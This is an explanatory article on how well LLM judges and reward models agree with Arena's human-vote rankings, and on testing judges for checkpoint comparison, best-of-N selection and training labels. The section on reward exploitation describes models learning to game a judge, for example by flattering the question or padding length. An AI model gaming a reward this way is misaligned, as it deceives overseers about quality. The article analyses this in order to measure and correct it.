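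Majority voting couldn't do much here, because if each of five judges independently recognises 25% of the invalid outputs, a majority recognises only 10% of them. AICET instead recommends treating an output as suspect if even a few judges reject it. With these five judges, requiring at least two rejections would catch 37% of the invalid outputs, and requiring only one would catch 76%. Each judge also rejects some valid outputs by mistake. If that happens 5% of the time, requiring two rejections would wrongly flag about 2% of the valid outputs, and requiring only one would flag 23%.

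A veto of this kind has no direct equivalent when judges compare two responses, because a vote against one is a vote for the other. In such comparisons, a panel helps if its members have opposing biases. Three of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred longer responses, so they would outvote the other two on pairs that differ mainly in length. Averaging the five judges' scores would let Claude's preference for short answers offset some of this bias. It would reduce formatting bias much less, since nearly all the measured formatting preferences favoured Markdown.

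Another option is to train a judge on human votes. Arena sells an automatic evaluation service built on such a model, which learns from millions of its users' votes to score each response. Arena says the model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. This is a company's claim about its own product, but a model trained on Arena's votes would plausibly predict those votes better. Such a judge will also learn any preference the voters have for length and formatting.

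## What Arena's ranking measures

An Arena vote records only which of two responses one visitor liked better. The visitor may have missed a factual error, and nobody asks them later whether the answer worked. Validating a judge by its rank correlation with Arena assumes that a ranking built from these votes is the right one to match.

### How much of a rating is style

In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), tested whether style was the reason. (LMSYS was the research group behind Arena at the time.) It added length, lists, headings and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model, in the same way as Arena-Hard's style control, but fitted the model to human votes. These are the style coefficients:

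| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of length difference is one standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer wins 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 56% of battles between equally strong systems, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out, presumably because formatted answers also tend to be longer. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the model.

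The adjustment moved some systems a long way:

| System | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with all four features it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts. The leading system stayed first.

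Across the 20 systems in LMSYS's full table, the adjusted and unadjusted ranks correlate at about ρ = 0.76. A benchmark that reproduced one ranking perfectly would therefore correlate only that well with the other, even though both come from the same votes.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. Explaining its reasoning step by step makes a model's answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct, so the regression can attribute some of the advantage of being correct to length. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

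Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji count and the response's tone, as classified by a Gemini model. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative ones did so 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the model to insult them. Tone was part of their request, so removing its effect also removes some credit for doing what they asked.

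### Preference and factual accuracy

Style control estimates who would win if the presentation were equal. It doesn't check whether either response is true. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that does, in four steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles and extracts the individual claims in each response that someone could check on the web.
2. Automated search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
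3. The response with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties if they are true on the whole and loses if they are false.
4. A Bradley–Terry model fits the human votes and the factuality results together, with a weight of 75% on the votes and 25% on factuality.

Suppose there are only two systems, and people prefer system A in 60% of battles but A wins only 40% on factuality. Its combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so it still leads. A would lose its lead only if it won less than 20% on factuality. If people preferred A in only 52% of battles, it would lose its lead by winning less than 44% on factuality. The adjustment therefore mostly reorders systems that were already close.

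Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and estimated that 87% were true. Preference and factuality scores correlated positively but only weakly. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

The new ranking has weaknesses as a standard, and Arena doesn't show it by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) warns that the fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. For example, a long answer that is 90% true can be more helpful than a short one that is entirely true, but it loses on factuality. The fact-checkers are also automated, so validating a judge against this ranking partly means comparing one automatic evaluator with another.

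Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found a similar gap between preference and accuracy. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgments but made no significant difference to crowdworkers' judgments.

There is also evidence that preferences can track correctness well. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five language models choose between answers to questions from five benchmarks with known solutions. The rankings from these choices had a τ above 0.79 with the rankings by accuracy. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and in those pairs the judges relied on superficial cues. Even those pairs gave a ranking with a τ of 0.68, so the cues carried some information about which model was generally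 better. These results are encouraging for Arena, but the judges were language models rather than Arena's voters, and the questions had definite answers.

### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Arena also lets companies test models under anonymous names before release. By April 2025, LMArena (2025) had counted more than 300 such evaluations. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice distorts the ranking. They used data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on Arena.

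*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta on Arena's main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, and 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then released one model publicly, and it ranked second.

As with judge set-ups, choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. A rating based on 1,000 votes in evenly matched battles has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of two identical variants will score 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. If the chosen variant then collects 3,000 new votes, the original 1,000 make up only a quarter of its total, and the 22-point excess falls to under 6.

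Variants usually differ, though. If their true appeal to Arena's voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring of 27 would come out about 46 points above the average variant, and about 35 of those points would remain however many new votes it got. The company would have found a variant that Arena's voters do prefer, which may be a better model or one that suits Arena unusually well.

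Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of the gain. Their summary of findings puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the text puts it at about 50 points for 20. They ran two small tests on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

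Access to battles was unequal too. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. A company whose model appears more often sees more of the visitors' prompts, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for its performance on other tasks.

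### Arena's reply and its later policy

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed much of the analysis:

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades with fresh votes |
| Identical models got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
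| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any company can submit as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The testing policy was unstated | Arena published it on 1 March 2024 |
| Open-source models received only 8.8% of the data | Including open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, the share is 40.9% |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts and no human votes |

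Arena also explained that it deliberately shows the best models more often, because visitors prefer them.

Some of these disputes are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues attribute 29.7% of the data to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's 40.9%. Both sides are partly right about the identical models. The 17-point gap between their scores is well within the noise, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

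Luck alone could also plausibly produce Arena's 11 points, since the calculation above gives about 14 points for the best of 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree mainly about gains that last. Arena argues that a lasting gain has to come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will instead find the variant best adapted to Arena.

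Llama 4 is some reason to worry about what Arena's ranking measures. The version first listed on Arena differed from the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version.

In the dispute over the 112% gain, Singh and colleagues cited Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena to justify using this automatically judged benchmark. Arena replied that Arena-Hard isn't representative of Arena, yet Li and colleagues, who worked on Arena, had presented it as a cheap way to predict Arena results. The correlation was calculated from 20 existing systems and can't show what happens when a system is trained specifically on Arena data.

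Arena has since changed several rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. This reduces the effect of unequal sampling on the scores, but it can't equalise how much data each company receives. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release.

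Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena promises a public list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical. But the policy includes neither of Singh and colleagues' main proposals, which were to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company.

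### Draws and decisive votes

Ratings usually count a draw as half a win for each system. If system A beats system B in 60 of 100 battles and loses the rest, it leads by about 70 rating points. Fifty additional draws lower A's share of wins to 85 out of 150, or 57%, and its lead to about 47 points. The smaller lead makes sense if a draw means the two systems are about equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that a draw often means the prompt was easy. They tested this on three sets of Arena battles, of which 30–40% were draws. Four rating systems predicted each result before updating on it. When the systems skipped updates on draws, their predictions became 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included draws. Removing the same number of battles at random didn't help.

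Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two systems' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. The gain in accuracy is small, and they updated the ratings one battle at a time, while Arena fits all its votes together. Still, if draws mostly reflect the prompts, a period with more easy prompts will make the same systems look closer.

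A few votes can also change which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top system on Arena from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. In both votes, the version that had been second lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on ideas for C++ projects. Such upsets are very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so each one has a large effect on the rating.

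This shows that the data couldn't reliably separate the two leaders, which matters to anyone who chooses a system because Arena ranks it first. It doesn't show that the two votes were mistakes.

### Why the standard moves

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and the mix changes over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compares battles from April to July 2025 with earlier ones and finds substantially more hard prompts and coding prompts in the recent data. Hard prompts made up 37% of the recent data and coding prompts 26%. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

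The category labels also change. The share of prompts labelled "instruction following" fell sharply, mostly because LMArena replaced the language model that assigns the labels. Comparing a benchmark with that category before and after the switch would mean using two different sets of battles, even though the category's name is the same.

An interface launched in May 2025 let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Each later round used a new pair of models, and both received the winning response as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. All the Gemini models did worse in them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The drop for Gemini was smaller when the previous response came from a Gemini model. Ratings that include the later rounds therefore partly measure how well a model continues a conversation that another model started.

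In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search, because style seemed to affect search answers differently. In September 2025, it began to filter out users with anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, it began to count votes from battles it had been creating out of 10% of its ordinary one-model chats, which brought in longer and harder prompts. In these battles, visitors favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a correction for each bias.

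An old correlation with Arena's ranking can still hold after an update. LMArena found that the effects of style were fairly stable over time, and Arena says that a major overhaul of its data processing in January 2026 changed ranks only minimally.

Removing old models also causes a problem when the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues point out that comparing two systems through a shared opponent then becomes unreliable. If A beat B when most prompts were casual questions, and B beat C after coding prompts had become common, it doesn't follow that A would beat C on either kind of prompt.

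### Correlations from 2024, models from 2026

The best-known correlations all use Arena rankings from spring 2024. Dubois and colleagues measured AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 in March, Li and colleagues used a ranking from April, and Lin and colleagues used one from May. A year later, Singh and colleagues repeated the old figure of 98.6% for Arena-Hard.

Arena reported on 2 April 2026 that the average score of its top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A model rated almost 500 points above another should win about 94% of their battles.

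Han and Kim's study comes close to an update because it tests 2026 judges on votes from 2025. But Han and Kim gave the judges Arena's own battles, so the study doesn't measure how well AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or WildBench would now match Arena using their own prompts and baselines.

With the same April 2026 post, Arena released the entire history of its leaderboards, including dates, categories and, for text, versions with and without style control. This makes a proper recalculation much easier. Arena doesn't report any correlations with the three benchmarks, but a researcher could match every system that has a benchmark score to the same version on Arena and calculate ρ and τ for each date. Doing this separately for hard prompts and all prompts, and with and without style control, would show how much of any change comes from the models and how much from the choice of ranking.

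Anyone validating a judge against current Arena data should leave out scores that don't come from people. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced automatic ratings, called AutoEval, for models that don't yet have enough votes. Including these ratings would inflate the judge's apparent agreement with people if the judge and AutoEval tend to rate the same kinds of answers highly.

### When the benchmark and Arena share prompts

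Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena's users, and its developers check its rankings against votes from the same site. This overlap is an advantage for predicting a system's place on Arena, but it makes the match weaker evidence for other purposes, because both rankings can reflect something specific to Arena.

Suppose a hospital wants a system that summarises medical notes. In a simple model, a system's Arena rating is the sum of general ability, with a variance of 1, and a knack for Arena's prompts, with a variance of 0.5. Its value to the hospital is the sum of the same general ability and a separate knack for medical notes, also with a variance of 0.5. One benchmark uses Arena's prompts and adds a little noise, with a variance of 0.1. Another uses unrelated prompts, so it measures general ability plus a third, separate knack with a variance of 0.5:

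| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena | Correlation with value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Arena's prompts | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Uses unrelated prompts | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first benchmark agrees far better with Arena's ranking but is slightly worse for the hospital. Singh and colleagues' training experiment suggests that models can learn skills that help mainly on Arena-style prompts, since training on Arena data improved results on Arena-Hard much more than on other tasks.

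AlpacaEval and WildBench get their prompts from sources other than Arena, so their agreement with Arena is somewhat stronger evidence that a ranking carries over to new prompts. But WildBench's prompts come from users of a public chatbot, and AlpacaEval's developers chose theirs to resemble requests to a public demo. The hospital's notes would differ from the prompts in all three benchmarks.

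## Testing a judge for uses other than ranking models

The hospital in that example at least wants a ranking of systems, which is what a benchmark provides. Developers also use judges to compare two checkpoints (saved versions of one model in training), to pick the best of several answers before a user sees any of them, to label training data, and to supply the reward that a model learns from. Each use depends on different verdicts, so the same high ρ can be good evidence for one use and almost none for another:

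| Use | What the judge has to tell apart | Mistakes that do most harm | What a high ρ with Arena says about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking very different systems | Averages over hundreds of prompts | Biases that differ between systems | A good deal, if the new systems resemble the old ones |
| Comparing two checkpoints | Averages that may be a point or two apart | Biases about whatever the training changed | Little, because most pairs behind ρ are further apart |
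| Choosing the best of several answers | One system's answers to one prompt | All of them, since nothing averages them out | Almost nothing |
| Labelling training data | One system's answers to thousands of prompts | Consistent biases, which the model learns | Almost nothing |
| Serving as a reward | Answers that change in order to score higher | Rare mistakes that a model can exploit | Almost nothing |

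### New systems and Arena's AutoEval

The obvious way to test a judge for ranking new systems is to have it rank systems that didn't exist when it was built. Arena has done this with AutoEval, which automatically rates models that have too few votes.

To rate a new model, Arena takes prompts and responses from recent battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both responses with a reward model it trained on human votes. It converts the difference between the scores into a probability of winning with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a response that scores 1.2 against 0.7 gets 62% of a win. Arena then combines these simulated votes with human votes on the other models. The new model gets a score on the usual scale in under an hour, labeled AutoEval until there are enough human votes to update it.

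For the test, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rated the models released after that. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live ranking. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. A model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52% of battles.

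Arena was testing a product it sells, so an outside replication would be useful. The test covers only one use, predicting the rating that Arena's own voters will give, and at most about three months of new models. Arena says that voters' preferences keep changing and the reward model has to keep up with them.

A judge can have a correlation this high and still give many wrong verdicts. If a judge such as GPT-5 matches 70% of votes, a reward model with the 8–10% advantage that Arena claims for its own would match between 76% and 80%, depending on whether the advantage is relative or in percentage points. Its verdict would still differ from at least one vote in five.

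### Comparing two checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints of one model is easier than comparing two companies' systems. The checkpoints usually write similarly, so many of a judge's biases affect both equally and cancel. But the true difference between them may be tiny, and judges agree less with Arena on systems that are close together, as Gao and colleagues found using their restricted τ. Training can also change style more than quality.

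Suppose a judge prefers a new checkpoint to the old one on 53% of 2,000 prompts. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new checkpoint's answers are 20% longer. To test whether length matters, the developer can pad the old checkpoint's answers without adding content and have the judge compare them with the originals. If the judge prefers the padded versions 54% of the time, length alone could explain the lead. This test isolates the feature that changed, which a correlation across dozens of unrelated systems can't do.

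Human votes on earlier checkpoints from the same kind of training would be even better. They cost more, but a developer who makes this comparison every week can reuse them.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-several selection, a system writes, say, four answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. All four come from the same system, so the ability to tell which systems are generally better doesn't help the judge choose among them.

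A judge that recognised which system wrote a response and always gave it that system's Arena rating as a score would rank systems exactly as Arena does. But it would give four answers from one system the same score, so using its scores to choose among them would amount to choosing at random.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

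recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, each averaged over all prompts. Choosing at random gives an average quality of 0.74. A judge that picks the second-best answer gets 0.70, so a near miss can be worse than a random choice.

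His main test uses 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each, all from Llama models with various settings. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a Pearson correlation with the reference scores of 0.47 across all answers and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a random choice, and its recovery was 21%.

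Robinson's equation for grouped data explains the gap, this time with prompts as the groups. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lies between prompts, which gives

r = 0.77 × r_g + 0.22 × r_w

With an r_w of 0.27, the second term contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had been unable to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41. Most of the correlation comes from recognising which prompts tend to get good answers.

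Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as expected if both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve. The within-prompt correlation is therefore a convenient estimate of how useful a judge is for this purpose.

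The choice of answers matters here as much as the choice of systems does for ρ. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

Ties caused some of GPT-5's low recovery. It used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. The advantage disappeared when judges compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with single scores, and GPT-5's was 69% and 80%. These last tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's recovery with single scores is hard to interpret when it was 21% in one test and 80% in another.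 A developer would have to measure a judge's recovery on their own prompts.

The main test also calls for caution because its reference scores came stored with the data rather than from new human votes, and its answers came from several set-ups instead of one. A pilot on 24 prompts used a single system, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. It had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%, which seems to illustrate the problem clearly, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

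More candidates also make the choice harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, reports that judges are less accurate when picking the one verified run from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing a single pair. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a judge that is right about each pair 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would prefer the verified run to all five flawed alternatives only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

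Long answers seem especially hard to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments on reports, surveys and stories that average more than 9,000 tokens. On pairs of stories, GPT-5.2 agreed with the reference preference 53% of the time, and 57% when given a list of criteria, compared with 50% for random guessing. Creative writing is a matter of taste, so nobody should expect 90% agreement, but a writing tool that uses such a judge to choose between drafts gains very little.

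### Labelling training data

Many chat models learn from pairs of responses with a label for the better one. If a judge or reward model supplies the labels, the real test is whether people prefer the model that results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran that test. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods for training on preferences.)

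Frick and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked the best of the 16 responses to each prompt and labelled it as better than another of them. Frick and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response of a pair and less likely to write the other. They put the nine copies on Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

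They had also measured how well each reward model predicted about 16,000 existing Arena votes on 20 other systems. That gives an accuracy for single verdicts and a ρ for the ranking of the 20 systems:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shorter response won | ρ with the human ranking | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 54.0% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
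| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 45.8% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 54.7% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 62.7% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

The system scored 1,178 before this training. Of the nine judges, Skywork Gemma ranked the 20 systems best, with a ρ of 0.95, but the model trained on its labels scored slightly below 1,178. Models trained on three other judges' labels also scored slightly lower, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that all four sets of labels may have made no difference. Training on Athene 70B's labels added 38 points, enough to beat the original system in about 55% of battles.

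Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the final scores best and that ρ and τ predicted almost nothing. Their table gives a Pearson correlation with the final score of 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for ρ. They suggest that accuracy works because it measures every pair separately, while a ranking merges thousands of verdicts into one number per system. The training set-up also helps explain the result, because all 16 responses come from one system, so a reward model's ability to tell GPT-4 from Llama 3 doesn't help.

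However, with only nine reward models, the 95% intervals overlap a great deal, running from about 0.08 to 0.93 for accuracy and from −0.69 to 0.64 for ρ. Without the two Athene models, which Frick and several co-authors helped to develop, the correlation for accuracy falls to 0.28. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method, a limit that Frick and his co-authors acknowledge. Skywork Gemma alone shows that a high ρ doesn't guarantee useful labels, but the experiment is weaker evidence that high accuracy does.

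Accuracy can hide a length bias too. A rule that prefers the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, more than three of the nine reward models did. The rule matched only 6.1% of the votes in which the shorter response had won. Developers of labelling judges should therefore split accuracy by the features that a model could learn to exploit.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They think a model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area, however good the labels are in others.

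A later benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), concludes more cautiously that high accuracy on it is a good guide to choosing the best of several answers. For RLHF, it finds high accuracy necessary but not enough, because the outcome also depends on the details of the training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their results in use. Its ρ is 0.26 for choosing the best of several answers and 0.37 for training with PPO, a method in which the reward model scores new responses as the model learns. Two older kinds of test did worse, at 0.14 or less. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, though. The benchmark also scores above 0.9 on another measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so how successful it appears depends on the measure.

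### When the model can exploit the judge

When a judge labels training data, its random mistakes mostly cancel out, but the model learns any consistent bias. The problem gets worse if the judge supplies the reward during training, because the model keeps producing new responses and moves towards whatever the judge scores highly.

A judge's rare mistake can become common when the judge is used to select responses. Suppose one response in 50 contains a trick that always gets the top score, such as an opening line that praises the question. In a benchmark, the trick affects 2% of each system's responses and hardly changes the ranking. But a judge that chooses the best of four responses will choose one with the trick 7.8% of the time, and with 32 responses, 48% of the time. Training with the judge's score as a reward also favors such responses, and the model can learn to produce the trick more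 often.

Frick and colleagues measure how well a reward model chooses from increasing numbers of responses, up to 32, on tasks with checkable answers. As the number of responses grows, so does the chance that one of them is right, and a good reward model should pick right answers more often. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models got worse beyond a certain number of responses because they scored some wrong answers higher than the right ones. Frick and colleagues say that choosing from 32 responses shifts a model's output about as far as PPO does, so a developer can look for this problem before using the reward model in training.

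*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from Nvidia, compares reward models of different sizes by training with each and testing the results on Arena-Hard. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, raised Arena-Hard scores mainly by making responses longer. With the largest, at 72 billion, response lengths were much more stable, and the trained model had the highest score under style control. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench did not always produce better results after training.

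One remedy for length bias is to remove it from the scores before training. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the average score that a reward model gives to responses of similar length and subtract it from each response's score. If responses of about 2,000 characters average 4.0 and those of about 500 average 3.0, a long response that scored 4.2 drops to 0.2 and a short one that scored 3.5 drops to 0.5, so the short one now ranks higher.

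Huang and colleagues tested the length correction in three uses. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. It also brought eight reward models' rankings of 184 systems closer to those of people and GPT-4. Models trained on the corrected labels had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, but this result would be more convincing with human votes, because AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that itself corrects for length. Like AlpacaEval's length control, the correction can take away credit that longer responses deserve.

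### Correcting the average with a few human labels

If a developer only needs a system's average score, it may be enough to measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference does this. The judge scores N responses, people and the judge both score n others, and the estimate is

corrected score = average judge verdict on the N responses + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the n responses

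Say a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 responses. People check 200 other responses and accept 60% of them, while the judge accepts 68% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 70 − 8 = 62%.

The correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance as

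variance = Var(judge verdict) / N + Var(judge verdict − human verdict) / n

The first term is tiny if N is large, and the second is small if the judge and people usually agree. If they disagree on 40 of the 200 responses in the example, with the judge alone accepting 28 and people alone accepting 12, the standard error is 3.1 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improves precision only modestly.

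A weighted average of the two estimates is more precise. With the best weight, about 0.6 on the corrected score, it gives 61% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Without a judge, it would take about 297 human labels to get the same precision. In general, even an unlimited number of judge verdicts can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's.

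Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor can't exceed two if the judge is no better at the task than the system it evaluates. Suppose a system and a judge each get 80 of 100 two-choice questions right, and the judge marks the system's answer as correct when it matches its own. In the most favourable case, they never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then accepts 60 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40, half of them correct. This gives r² = 0.375, so 100 human labels are worth at most 160. If both get 95 questions right, 100 labels are worth at most 190.

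In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than the theory allows. They rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. This is a problem for developers, who most want help with new systems that may be better than any judge.

Without a correction, a judge can rank systems stronger than itself in reverse order. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions. System A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and system B is right on the same 80 and 10 more. The judge marks each system down only where the system is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, even though B is better. A correlation with Arena calculated from weaker systems would not reveal this problem, so the systems held out for a test should include some that are stronger than the judge.

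Developers can also estimate how often the judge accepts good and bad responses, then use those rates to calculate the true share of good responses from its score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. In the earlier example, a judge that accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones gave a score of 60% to a system that is right half the time. If the developer only knows that the judge accepts between 25% and 35% of bad responses, the same score means the true share is between about 45% and 54%.

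Human labels for one system can't simply be used to correct the judge's scores for another, because the judge's bias may differ between them. All these methods also correct averages. Raising or lowering all of one system's scores by 8 points doesn't change which of its answers scores highest, so these methods don't help in choosing among its answers.

### Which level of agreement to test

Brocai and Becker argue that the most direct test of a judge is whether its ranking matches people's, and that inconsistency on single pairs shouldn't disqualify it. Mistakes about nearly equal items have little effect on a ranking, so people who test a judge by ordinary accuracy may reject one that ranks well.

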